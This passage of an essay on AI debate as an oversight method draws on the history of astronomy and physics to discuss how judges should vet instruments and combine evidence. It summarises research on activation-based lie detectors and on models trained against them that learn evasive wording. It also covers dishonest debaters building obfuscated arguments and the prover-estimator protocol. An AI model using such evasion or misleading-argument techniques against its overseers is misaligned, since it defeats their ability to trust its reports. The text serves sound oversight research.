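Hubble calculated a distance of about 900,000 light-years, far outside even Shapley's Milky Way. Henry Norris Russell, who had supported Shapley in 1920, read the paper to a scientific meeting around New Year 1925, and astronomers there felt it had settled the matter.

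Hubble's distance to Andromeda was badly wrong because astronomers had calibrated one of the two kinds of Cepheid with the other. Andromeda is about 2.5 million light-years away, nearly three times as far as he thought. But even if he had overestimated the distance by the same factor, Andromeda would still have been outside Shapley's Milky Way. An inaccurate instrument can still settle a question if the two answers are far enough apart.

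Curtis had never trusted Cepheids, but he welcomed Hubble's result, saying it made his theory "doubly certain". His approval is weak evidence because he already believed the theory. Shapley's reaction is stronger evidence because he had used Cepheids to measure the Milky Way and could hardly reject them when they led to a result he disliked. When Hubble's letter arrived, he told a colleague that it had destroyed his universe. Before anyone takes a reading, a judge should therefore ask both debaters which instruments they trust.

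### How astronomers came to trust the telescope

Hubble's colleagues already accepted telescopes, but Galileo's readers did not when he asked them in March 1610 to believe that four moons circled Jupiter. Consolmagno (2016) observes in *Across the Universe* that they couldn't rule out that the dots near Jupiter were artefacts of the lenses. When Galileo showed his telescope in Bologna that April, the astronomer Giovanni Magini and his assistant Martin Horky took the moons for an optical illusion, according to *Martin Horky*, a biographical note from the science museum in Florence (IMSS). Horky complained that the instrument worked wonderfully on the ground but made some single stars look double. His objection was fair, because he had tried the telescope on objects he thought he knew and it seemed to fail.

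Tests on known objects answered part of the worry. In Venice, Galileo had pointed out ships that nobody could yet see with the naked eye, and the ships later came into view. He also published a way to check a telescope's power. The user draws two circles, one with 400 times the area of the other, and looks at the small one through the telescope and the large one with the naked eye. If they look the same size, the telescope magnifies 20 times, which Galileo said was the minimum needed to see everything he described.

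Independent users answered the remaining doubts about the telescope. Biagioli argues in *Replication or Monopoly?* that Galileo kept good telescopes from other astronomers because he feared they would make the next discoveries. He sent them to princes and cardinals instead. Yet Antonio Santini, a Venetian merchant with no particular training in optics, built his own telescope and saw Jupiter's moons within two months of Galileo's book. Johannes Kepler saw them in late summer through a telescope Galileo had sent to the Elector of Cologne. Kepler had his companions separately draw what they saw, then compare drawings. Observers in England and France had confirmed the moons by the end of November.

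The most influential confirmation came from the Jesuit mathematicians of the Roman College, whose leader, Christoph Clavius, had reportedly joked that seeing the moons would first require building a telescope that put them there. According to Ledvoňová's (2016) study of the Jesuits' reaction, *„Nyní jsem hvězdným poslem já“*, their first telescope showed many new stars but no moons. They saw the moons in November 1610, once they had two better instruments. In April 1611 Cardinal Robert Bellarmine asked them whether Galileo's discoveries were real, and they replied within days.

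Clavius and his colleagues confirmed Jupiter's moons and the phases of Venus without hesitation. Saturn looked oblong to them, whereas Galileo saw three separate bodies. Both were seeing the planet's rings through telescopes too weak to resolve them, so they disagreed where their instruments were least reliable. Clavius and his younger colleagues agreed on what the Moon looked like through the telescope but not on why. Clavius thought its patches came from differences in density, while the others accepted Galileo's mountains.

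### Testing an instrument before using it

These cases suggest a procedure for any new instrument that a debate judge might use:

1. Collect cases with known answers that resemble the disputed one.
2. Run the instrument on them and count false alarms and misses separately.
3. Ask both debaters to accept the instrument and to say what each reading would mean.
4. Use it on the disputed case, and have someone else repeat the reading.

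Testing the instrument on known cases can avoid the experimenter's regress, because the judge can learn whether it works without first deciding the dispute. The judge needs many such cases, since an instrument that is wrong 5% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting 60 in a row right. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, the judge needs about 300 cases without a mistake.

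The first step is also the easiest to get wrong. Astronomers calibrated Cepheids carefully, but they used the wrong kind. The instruments proposed for AI judges have similar problems.

### Verified quotations

The simplest such instrument checks whether a debater is quoting accurately. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had AI models debate questions about science-fiction stories that the judge couldn't read. Software compared each quotation with the story and marked it as verified only if the words matched exactly. The researchers instructed the judge to trust only verified quotations.

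| What the judge had | Human judges correct | AI judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| One consultant, with verified quotations | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters, with verified quotations | 88% | 76% |

An exact-match check is almost never wrong about whether certain words are in the text, but it cannot show whether a passage is relevant or whether the next sentence reverses its meaning. The consultant had the same tool as the debaters, yet AI judges who relied on the consultant did only slightly better than guessing. Most of the benefit for these judges came from having an opponent who could quote the rest of the passage.

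Those debaters were models from 2023, much weaker than today's. Later in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind also found that judges did better with a debate than alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. On tasks without that gap, the results were mixed. An accurate but irrelevant quotation can also mislead a judge, as true but irrelevant claims did in the 2026 experiment with imaginary continents.

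Training can teach a debater to choose passages that mislead, though not to fake an exact match if the judge's software does the matching on the judge's own copy of the text. Khan and colleagues had models write up to 16 versions of an argument and kept the most persuasive. Judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate with a consultant. This is encouraging for debate, although this kind of selection puts much less pressure on debaters to persuade than training would.

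### Search and retrieval

A search tool lets the judge look beyond the texts the debaters chose. It searches whatever documents someone has collected, so its error rate depends on the collection and the question. In tests by Findeis and colleagues, search and other tools helped an AI judge much less when its prompt was already detailed.

Search works worst when the truth is surprising, because most documents repeat the accepted view. A judge who searched the astronomy literature in 1923 would have found van Maanen's measurements of rotating spiral nebulae, and textbooks that had adopted Shapley's huge Milky Way. The judge could have quoted all of these accurately and still wrongly concluded that the nebulae were not separate galaxies. The judge needs to search for the basis of a claim, such as who made the measurement and whether anyone repeated it, instead of counting the documents that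 agree.

Training could teach debaters to phrase claims so that the judge's searches return favourable pages. To counter this, the judge can run search terms suggested by each debater. Debaters who can publish on the internet could also create favourable pages. Searching only a fixed collection that predates the debate keeps those pages out of the results. The judge should also test the search tool on false claims to see how often it returns a document that seems to support them.

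### Reading a debater's activations

A more ambitious instrument measures activity inside the debater. As a language model processes text, it produces lists of numbers called activations. Researchers record these while a model makes true and false statements, then train a probe, a simple classifier meant to distinguish the two. If **h** is the list of activations, a linear probe computes **w** · **h** + *b* and reports a lie when the result is above a threshold. Training sets the weights **w** and the constant *b*.

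In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested lie detectors in two settings. In the first, they instructed a model to lie about facts it knew. In the second, they trained models to hold a hidden belief and deny it. One such model believed that its user was a woman. It denied knowing the user's gender but used feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French.

The table gives the median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements cleared. Guessing would score 0.50.

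| What the detector reads | Lying on instruction | Lying after training |
|---|---|---|
| Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Activations when the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Yes-or-no answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

If false alarms and misses are equally common, a balanced accuracy of 0.65 gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. If a judge gives a surprising answer a 5% chance of being right and the detector then flags the opponent as lying, the judge should raise that chance to only about 9%.

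A fourth detector, an AI model that read the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained models. But Cooney and colleagues had kept only lies where the written reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which gave this detector an advantage. They had to check what the models believed, because a model that has come to believe a falsehood isn't lying when it repeats it. Collecting confirmed lies to test a detector therefore already requires some way of detecting lies.

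They also found that an earlier study had set its threshold incorrectly. That study had reported catching at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms. With the threshold corrected, its detector caught 73.2%.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, examined what such probes really respond to. They asked a model for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared two replies, "(13)" and "[11]". The first is true but breaks the instruction, while the second is false but obeys it. A probe that detects truth should prefer the first. On Llama 3.3 70B, nearly all the earlier probes preferred the false answers, one of them in about 97% of comparisons. The only exception failed badly on other tests. The probes had learned to recognise obedience, which usually goes with truth in their training data.

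This is a serious problem for debate, because when the person running a debate assigns the sides, the debater arguing for the false answer is following instructions just as much as the honest one. A probe that responds to obedience might not flag either debater.

von Klinski and colleagues built a new probe from examples in which truth and obedience conflict, and it passed all their tests. They expect that other misleading correlations remain. On another model, Gemma 4, an older probe had also done well on all three of their tests for such correlations, but it usually ranked false answers above true ones when the model was playing a character such as a flat-earther.

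None of these figures shows what happens when a model trains against the detector. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) found that such training can make a model either honest or evasive. Their detector put the probability of a lie above 0.999 for lies told in slang, in verse and in a foreign language, but at only 0.07 for a carefully worded lie. Some of the models they trained learned to use evasive wording and partial truths. They concluded that such training is safest when the detector is very accurate and strong constraints keep the model close to an honest one.

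In debate the verdict is the reward, so the debaters train against any detector that influences verdicts. The judge can reduce this pressure by keeping the detector out of training and using it only for audits. If it influences training, the judge has to measure the detector's error rate again afterwards.

Even a perfect lie detector would only reveal what a debater believes. Shapley believed in his single enormous galaxy and van Maanen believed in his rotations, so a lie detector at the Washington debate would have found no one lying.

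### When the stronger debater supplies the instrument

A judge may be unable to build or understand the instrument needed to settle a dispute. If a debater much more capable than the judge offers to supply one, the judge is like Galileo's guests, who could look through his telescope while he stood beside it but could not take it away. They needed a telescope from someone else, which Santini and the Jesuits later provided. An AI judge could likewise ask a separate system, with no stake in the answer, to build a second instrument from a written description.

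Another remedy is to give both debaters full access to the instrument, including its code, its raw readings and the right to run it on their own cases. The weaker side can then look for the equivalent of Horky's double stars. Irving made a related suggestion in an online discussion, to let one debater see the other's thoughts or the context it is working from. He expects that two similar debaters could then hide little from each other. He adds that this fails if one debater is stronger or very different, because it could make arguments that the other cannot answer. Two copies of the same model come closest to meeting his condition, but they may share blind spots.

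The judge can also test the instrument by mixing the disputed case with others whose answers are known, say 99 of them, so that the supplier can't tell which is which. If the supplier has rigged the instrument to give one false reading, there is only a 1% chance that it falls on the disputed case. Otherwise, the judge will catch it. If the instrument gives more than one false reading, at least one must fall on a known case, so the judge is certain to catch it.

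This protection disappears if the supplier can recognise the disputed case, and it often can, because known cases tend to be easier and more familiar than a question still in dispute. The best cases to use are surprising truths that experts have settled recently and that neither the supplier nor its model has seen. Such cases are scarce, and each is useful only until the supplier learns the answer.

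## Weighing many lines of evidence

In 1900 no instrument could show an atom, and some leading scientists doubted that atoms existed. Wilhelm Ostwald, one of the founders of physical chemistry, thought chemists could describe matter in terms of energy and leave atoms out. The dispute was largely over about a decade later, because physicists studying very different phenomena kept getting about the same value for Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a mole of a substance.

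### Thirteen ways to count molecules

Avogadro's number, *N*, is the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, such as 32 grams of oxygen, so no such number would exist if matter were continuous.

The French physicist Jean Perrin measured *N* from 1908 with tiny grains of resin in water. The grains are denser than water but don't all sink, because water molecules keep hitting them. They thin out with height, as the atmosphere does. In one experiment, the number of grains fell by half about every 0.03 mm. Oxygen at the same temperature would thin by half about every 5.4 km, which is 180 million times as far. If a grain behaves like a very large molecule, it must weigh 180 million times as much as an oxygen molecule, after allowing for its buoyancy in water. Perrin knew the size and density of his grains, so he could work out the weight of one oxygen molecule and then how many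 make up 32 grams of oxygen.

Perrin (1916), in *Atoms*, listed thirteen values from different phenomena. The table gives eight of them.

| What the physicists measured | *N*, in units of 10²³ |
|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | 6.2 |
| Resin grains: how they thin out with height | 6.8 |
| Resin grains: how far they wander | 6.9 |
| Resin grains: how they rotate | 6.5 |
| Cloudiness of fluids near their critical point | 7.5 |
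| Blue of the sky | 6.0 |
| Light from hot bodies | 6.4 |
| Helium produced by radium | 6.4 |

All thirteen values lie between 6.0 and 7.5. *Viscosity from Newton to Modern Non-equilibrium Statistical Mechanics*, a history of the physics of fluids, calls this range "quite narrow". The modern value is 6.02.

For the last row, physicists counted the particles that radium gives off and measured how much helium collected. Each particle becomes one helium atom, so the two figures give the number of atoms in a known amount of gas. A mistake about the size of resin grains could not affect that count. If atoms did not exist, there would be no reason for this method to agree with the one that used resin grains.

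*Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), a paper on legal proof, describes the same effect with witnesses. Two witnesses who tell the same unusual story may both be lying, but liars working separately would probably have invented different stories. If each liar chose from the same 100 equally likely stories, their stories would match one time in 100.

Ostwald changed his mind about atoms before Perrin published the full list. In a 1909 edition of his chemistry textbook, he wrote that scientists now had "experimental evidence of the discrete or grained nature of matter" (translation quoted in *Albert Einstein*, a survey of Einstein's 1905 work). He cited J. J. Thomson's counting of electrically charged gas particles and the measurements of grains by Perrin and others. Pierre Duhem, who had argued that no experiment tests a hypothesis in isolation, never accepted atoms.

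van Fraassen (2008), in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, objects to the usual lesson that Perrin's work established the reality of atoms. Each calculation of *N* already assumes a theory of molecules. Perrin's first method, for instance, treats a grain as a giant molecule. On van Fraassen's view, the agreement shows that physicists could measure the theory's quantities consistently, which falls short of showing that molecules exist. He is right about the assumption, but the thirteen values could have disagreed, and a theory of continuous matter gave no reason why they shouldn't. A judge who only has to choose between two answers can therefore give the agreement a great deal of weight.

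It also matters that all the methods measured the same number. *Cosmology and Convention* (2017) argues that the similar argument for the standard model of cosmology is much weaker, partly because it does not rest on repeated measurements of a single quantity.

### What ten agreeing items are worth

Suppose a debater presents ten items of evidence, each twice as probable if her answer is true as if it is false. If the items are independent, the judge can multiply their likelihood ratios to get a combined ratio of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If all ten repeat one source, the combined ratio is 2. A judge who initially gave the answer a 5% probability should end at 98% in the first case and 10% in the second.

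Most evidence is only partly independent. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula for items whose errors follow a bell curve with the same spread. If the correlation between any two errors is ρ, then *k* items are worth *k*/[1 + (*k* − 1)ρ] independent ones.

| Correlation between errors | Worth of ten items | Combined likelihood ratio | Judge's belief, starting from 5% |
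|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,024 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 38 | 67% |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 12 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 16% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 10% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 cuts the ratio from 1,024 to 38. At 0.2, evidence of the same kind can never be worth more than five independent items, however much is added, because the formula levels off at 1/ρ. The same applies to opinions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges supplied only as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones.

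The judge's main task is therefore to find shared errors. For each pair of items, the judge can ask what single mistake would make both wrong. In Perrin's list, the values from resin grains all depend on the measured grain size. The three in the table are 8 to 14% above the modern value, so they probably share an error. A cautious judge would count them as little more than one item, which still leaves the values from gases, the sky and radium.

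Agreement can also mislead if people look for mistakes only in results that disagree. Einstein's doctoral thesis gave a value of *N* well below Perrin's. According to *On Einstein's Doctoral Thesis*, one of Perrin's students tested the thesis's formula for how much suspended particles thicken a liquid, and found nearly three times the predicted effect. Einstein then had the calculation checked, which turned up a mistake, and his corrected value agreed with Perrin's. If the first value had matched, people might not have looked for the mistake. A judge should ask whether anyone has examined the items that agree as closely as the ones that disagree.

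### How AI judges treat copies

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested whether AI judges mistake copies for confirmation. They made up false claims about imaginary people and showed each judge either one news report of a claim or three identical reprints from different outlets. A third version added a note that the reprints all came from one source. The table shows how often the judges accepted the false claims.

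| Judge | One report | Three reprints | Three reprints with the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

In a debate, the opponent would supply the note. These judges were all older models, and the note fully protected only the strongest of them. Even that judge accepted 36% of the claims when the three reports were reworded versions of one story. Text-comparison software would not have helped, because in a separate test it matched none of the AI-reworded articles to their originals.

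Stronger models can make the opposite mistake and throw away real evidence. Shao and colleagues gave several newer models six reports, three from each of two sources, and told them how closely the reports from one source depended on each other. When the errors were unrelated, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probabilities. When told to count each source only once, both models followed the instruction, and their answers were typically off by about 20 percentage points. A judge therefore has to estimate how closely the errors in two items are related, usually without being told.

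*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that AI debaters' messages may also overlap if the debaters share a model family, documents or tools.

### Why one line of argument is not enough

A debate follows a single line of argument, so the judge may examine only one item closely. In the original proposal by Irving and colleagues, a debater can win by refuting any one of the opponent's points. That rule makes sense for a proof, which needs every step, but not for a case like Perrin's. If an opponent refutes one of ten independent items, each with a ratio of 2, the combined ratio drops from 1,024 to 512, and the judge's belief should fall only from 98% to 96%. A judge who has just seen the refutation may think the whole case has failed.

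Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater summarise all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. They expect this to work when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition. Likelihood ratios from independent pieces of evidence combine this way because their logarithms add, so the debaters can trace an inflated total to an inflated item, as they would trace a false count of primes. This fails when the items share errors, because how much one item should count then depends on which others the judge has already counted.

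Their other remedy is to make debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. Perrin could have said that his estimate from the blue of the sky was rough, and an opponent who pointed this out would not have weakened his case. Irving and colleagues warn that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

The judge also needs a suitable way to score the confidence that debaters state. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano gave the example of a claim that is 98% likely to be true. If the judge rewards whoever gave the higher probability to what turned out to be true, then in 98 cases out of 100 a debater who says 99.99% will beat an honest one who says 98%. They therefore scored debaters by the logarithm of the probability they had given to the truth. The exaggerator then scores about 0.02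 more than the honest debater when the claim is true and about 5.3 less when it is false, so the honest debater scores higher on average.

### Obfuscated arguments

Scoring does not help when a long argument contains a flaw that neither debater can find. Suppose an argument depends on 100 steps, each of which independently has a 99% chance of being sound. The probability that the whole argument is sound is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, yet a judge who checks one step at random will almost certainly find nothing wrong.

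Barnes and Christiano ran debates on physics questions with human debaters and judges, and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument for a false answer in which no single step stood out as false. The debater chooses a subclaim that would be true if the false answer were right and has about an even chance of being true anyway, then assumes it and moves on to another. After ten independent subclaims of this kind, the chance that all are true is only 1 in 1,024.

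The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct. In both debates, the judge sees a complicated argument whose steps pass inspection, and which one debater trusts and the other doesn't.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would expose a fatal flaw. The argument must therefore be short or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. Separate lines of evidence can provide this robustness. If thirty steps, each 99% reliable, form a single chain, the argument has a 74% chance of being sound. If they form three independent chains of ten, any one of which would establish the conclusion, the chance that at least one is sound is 99.9%.

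### Prover-estimator debate

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation by having the honest debater write out the full argument, which is often impractical. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, instead make the second debater's task easier. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the false step and only has to say how likely each step is to be true. In the version revised in July 2026, the debate runs as follows:

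1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob gives his probability that the answer is yes, and Alice earns a small reward if a random draw from that probability matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and names a few subclaims that would settle the question.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together. These imply a new probability for the original claim.
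4. If the probability has moved in the direction Alice named, she gains the size of the change on average and Bob loses it. If it has moved the other way, she pays him.
5. Alice picks a subclaim that she thinks Bob has misjudged, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for that subclaim.
6. In the last round, the judge's verdict on the remaining claim takes the place of Bob's new probability.

Suppose Alice is lying and has presented 100 subclaims. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 99% chance of being true. Alice picks one and bets that Bob's figure is too low. She gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so her average gain is zero, and Bob has defended himself without finding the false subclaim.

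The problem arises when Alice is honest and all 100 subclaims are true. A dishonest Bob can call the main claim false, say that exactly one subclaim is wrong, and again give each a 99% chance of being true. His figures are consistent with each other. Alice knows every subclaim is true, but she gains only 0.01 whichever one she picks. Bob therefore loses almost nothing by telling a large lie, and the judge has seen the same numbers as in the first debate.

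Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such cases with a stability condition. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of its subclaims can make its conclusion wrong with probability at most ρε. Here ρ is the sensitivity measure from the example of the 10,000 patient files, not the correlation in the formula above. It is 100 for the chain of 100 steps, but only 4 for a claim that needs support from a majority of studies and has it from two-thirds. To deny the majority claim outright, Bob would have to be wrong by at least 25 percentage points about some study, and Alice could pick that study.

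Each round carries ρ times the reward of the round before, so catching Bob late makes up for earlier losses. With *d* + 1 rounds, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice with a stable argument an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), provided she can answer every subclaim. If Alice answers correctly only a fraction *a* of the time, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average payoff to at most *a*/ρ^(*d*+1) + η, where η shrinks as he uses more computation. Alice therefore does better by being honest. This upper bound holds even when her argument is unstable, so an unstable argument never helps a liar, but an honest Alice who has no other argument will lose too.

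Stability also affects how many debates training requires. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that useful feedback takes on the order of ρ^*d* debates. For *d* = 5, that is about 1,000 if ρ is 4 and 10 billion if ρ is 100.

### How far independent evidence helps

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post about the first version of the protocol, reported a proof that enough independent evidence always makes a stable argument possible. The idea was to take a majority vote among the items, so that a few errors would not change the result. Three of the paper's authors later found an error in how that version defined stability. The revised paper corrects the main theorem but doesn't include the proof about independent evidence. Its example of a majority of studies still shows how having more evidence than necessary can make an argument stable.

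The revised condition measures how many items would have to be wrong, but not whether one mistake could make them all wrong. If the agreed rule is to accept a claim when most reports support it, ten reprints of one report satisfy the condition as easily as ten separate measurements. So somebody has to group the items by source before the debate starts. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a person shown three pieces of evidence can tell if they are independent, and leave the question open.

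The theorem leaves out other things a judge would need. It concerns average payoffs, so the verdict in a particular debate can still be wrong. It shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but nobody could use the procedure in the proof to find it, because that procedure needs the true answers. The bound on Bob's computation also grows as 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in a round, so ten subclaims give a factor of about a billion. The theorem also requires Bob to know roughly what Alice knows.

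In a comment on the post, Barnes praised the mathematics but doubted that the protocol solves the examples that prompted it, because stability excludes any argument in which errors accumulate. She also thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence. Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments.

A first attempt to train models this way failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, very small by current standards, on questions about long texts. In the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed near 60% and the prover's average reward stayed mostly negative. The provers often produced subclaims barely related to the original claim. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn, and say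 that their result does not refute the protocol. They used short debates and did not test obfuscated arguments, so the experiment mainly shows that very small models can't debate in this way.

### The Rootclaim debate

Two human judges faced a similar task in a debate on the origin of COVID-19. Rootclaim, a company founded by the entrepreneur Saar Wilf, answers disputed questions by multiplying likelihood ratios. It had concluded that the virus probably came from a laboratory in Wuhan and offered to defend that conclusion in a debate with $100,000 at stake. Peter Miller, an amateur who had studied the question, accepted and argued that the virus had passed from animals to people at the city's Huanan market.

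Both sides accepted the judges, a microbiologist and an applied mathematician. The debate lasted about 15 hours over three video sessions, which covered the early cases, the virus's genome and the overall probabilities. The judges could question the debaters and read their written material, but nobody ran a new experiment. In February 2024 both judges decided for Miller.

The debaters agreed on many of the observations but gave them very different weights. In his account of the debate, the blogger Scott Alexander compared six people's final odds, including those of both debaters and both judges. The odds spanned 23 orders of magnitude, although he thought Miller's extreme figure was partly a joke. Gaps this large arise easily when people multiply many factors together. Two people who disagree by a factor of 200 on each of ten items end up 10²³ apart.

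Much of the argument was about whether one bias could explain several pieces of evidence. Many of the earliest known patients had links to the market, and positive samples were concentrated where traders sold wild animals. Rootclaim's side replied that outbreaks get noticed in crowded markets and that investigators looked hardest for cases and samples there, which could explain both patterns. Miller's side answered that early patients with no known link to the market also lived near it.

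Rootclaim also relied on overlapping evidence. It cited the coronavirus laboratory in Wuhan and an unusual feature of the virus's genome, which resembles a change that the laboratory's collaborators had proposed in a 2018 grant application. The weight of both depends on how likely the laboratory was to have done such work.

After losing, Rootclaim stood by its conclusion. It argued that the judges had been far too confident in the evidence from the market because they had not allowed enough for explanations nobody had thought of. It also objected that a live debate favours whoever can recall more facts and gives judges no time to check them.

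The first objection is a sound general warning, for the same reason that an unreliable set-up weakens an experiment. If there is a 1% chance that the observation was bound to occur under either answer, a likelihood ratio of 10,000 falls to about 99. The same discount applies to Rootclaim's own large ratios, so the warning alone favours neither side. The second objection is a good reason to give judges written arguments and time to check them, though Rootclaim had agreed to the format.

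The argument continued after the verdict. In March 2024 Alexander put the probability of an animal origin at about 90%, and Rootclaim replied that he had repeated the judges' mistakes. The physicist Michael Weissman published a calculation that favoured a laboratory origin. In January 2025 the US Central Intelligence Agency judged a research-related origin more likely, but with low confidence. In June 2025 the World Health Organization's advisory group said that most of the available evidence supported an animal origin, but that it could not rule out a laboratory leak without data that China had not provided.

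## Scoring predictions made before the answer is known

In the Rootclaim debate, both sides already knew most of the evidence and could fit their explanations to it. A debater who has to predict a fact before seeing it can't fit an explanation to that fact. Such predictions can be impressive. In 1846, Urbain Le Verrier calculated where to look for an unknown planet, and astronomers found Neptune close to that position. But he later used similar reasoning to infer another planet, Vulcan, which doesn't exist.

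### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s, Uranus had strayed from the path that Newton's theory implied. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier supposed that an undiscovered planet was pulling on it, and calculated where that planet should be. His letter reached Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory on 23 September 1846. Galle found Neptune that night, within 1° of the predicted position. A random guess along the band of sky where the planets move would come that close about once in 180 attempts.

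In 1859 Le Verrier reported that the point of Mercury's orbit nearest the Sun was shifting by about 38 arcseconds a century more than the known planets could explain. He again inferred unseen matter, this time a planet or a group of small bodies inside Mercury's orbit. A country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, said he had seen a small dark object cross the Sun that March. Le Verrier visited him in December and soon announced the discovery of a planet, which he called Vulcan. Astronomers searched for decades but never confirmed it. In 1915 Albert Einstein explained the shift with general relativity, his new theory of gravity, without an extra planet.

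Le Verrier trusted Newton's law and inferred unseen matter to explain the orbits of both Uranus and Mercury. He was right about Uranus, but for Mercury the law was slightly wrong. If a judge starts by treating every possible success rate for a method as equally likely, one success raises the expected rate to two-thirds, and a failure after that brings it back to a half. Galle's observation was excellent evidence for Neptune but weak evidence for the next planet Le Verrier inferred. Likewise, a debater who predicts one hidden fact correctly should get credit only on that question.

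### Whether a prediction counts for more

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) distinguishes two ways a theory can match a fact. The match is a prediction if nobody had verified the fact when the theory was constructed, and an accommodation if somebody had. Predictivism is the view that a fact supports a theory more strongly when it was predicted than when it was accommodated.

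Philosophers have long disagreed about whether evidence supports a theory more when the theory predicted it than when the theory was made to fit it. Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, lists William Whewell, Charles Peirce and Karl Popper among those who thought it does, and John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes among those who thought it doesn't. Maher argues that it does, using an example about coin tosses. If someone writes down the results of 100 tosses in advance and the first 99 are right, most people would bet on the last one too. If someone sees 99 results and then writes down a list of 100 that matches them, nobody has a reason to trust the last entry, even if the list and the results are the same as in the first case.

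Keynes thought the special value of prediction was imaginary. In his view, evidence supports a hypothesis because of the logical relation between them, regardless of when anyone thought of the hypothesis. Someone who agrees with Keynes can say that the coin tosses are evidence about the person who wrote the list, who must have some way of knowing the results. That seems right, but a debate judge often needs to find out whether a debater has some way of knowing the answer.

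General relativity shows how physicists have treated the two kinds of evidence. The theory explained Mercury's orbit and predicted that starlight passing the edge of the Sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds, twice the value calculated from Newton's theory. British expeditions photographed the stars around the Sun during the eclipse of May 1919, and their better photographs gave values of about 1.98 and 1.61. In 1989 the historian Stephen Brush examined what physicists wrote after the eclipse and found little sign that they gave the bending of light extra weight because Einstein had predicted it. Some considered Mercury's orbit the stronger evidence, because theorists had tried for more than fifty years to explain it in other ways and failed, but had only begun to look for other explanations of the bending.

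Einstein also had nothing to adjust to make his theory fit Mercury. In general relativity, the extra shift per orbit is

6π*GM*/[*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²)],

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the Sun's mass, *c* the speed of light, *a* Mercury's average distance from the Sun and *e* a measure of how elongated its orbit is. Scientists had already measured all of these, and together they give 43 arcseconds a century, which is the modern value of the unexplained shift. Le Verrier could have matched almost any shift by choosing a suitable mass and distance for Vulcan.

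The philosopher John Worrall, who studied the documents on Fresnel's prize, argues in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* that a fact supports a theory less if the theorist used it to fill in part of the theory. He thinks it doesn't matter whether the theory or the evidence came first. His view explains why Mercury's orbit supported Einstein's theory but not the existence of Vulcan.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, explain that accommodation, or building a theory to fit known facts, can lead to overfitting. A theorist overfits by adjusting a theory so closely to the data that it also matches the chance errors. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass exactly through ten points and still miss the eleventh by a long way. A successful prediction is evidence that the theorist has avoided overfitting. Hitchcock and Sober suggest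 that accommodation is a poor method only when theorists don't guard against overfitting. A statistician can guard against it, for example, by marking a theory down for each adjustable number.

A debate judge cannot count the adjustable numbers in a speech or see how many explanations a debater tried and dropped beforehand. The judge should therefore give predictions extra weight, even if Keynes is right about a judge who could see everything. The judge also needs a record of when each prediction was made. *State of the field* quotes the philosopher Michael Gardner, who compares lying about having predicted a result to fabricating a result.

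Waiting for the answer is often impossible. In 1705 Edmond Halley predicted that the comet of 1682 would return around the end of 1758. He died in 1742, long before a farmer near Dresden saw the comet on Christmas Day 1758. A debate used for training needs a verdict within hours or weeks, so the person running it has to find something the debaters can predict and the judge can check in that time.

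### Ten hidden observations

The easiest substitute is held-out data, meaning existing observations that the debaters don't see until they have made their predictions. Suppose Alice argues that a disease comes from a river's water and Bob blames something else. The judge has old health records from ten towns along the river. Before seeing them, Alice gives each town a 0.8 chance of having had an outbreak and Bob gives each a 0.4 chance. The records show that eight towns had one.

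An outbreak is twice as probable on Alice's account as on Bob's (0.8/0.4), and a town without one is a third as probable (0.2/0.6). The likelihood ratio is therefore

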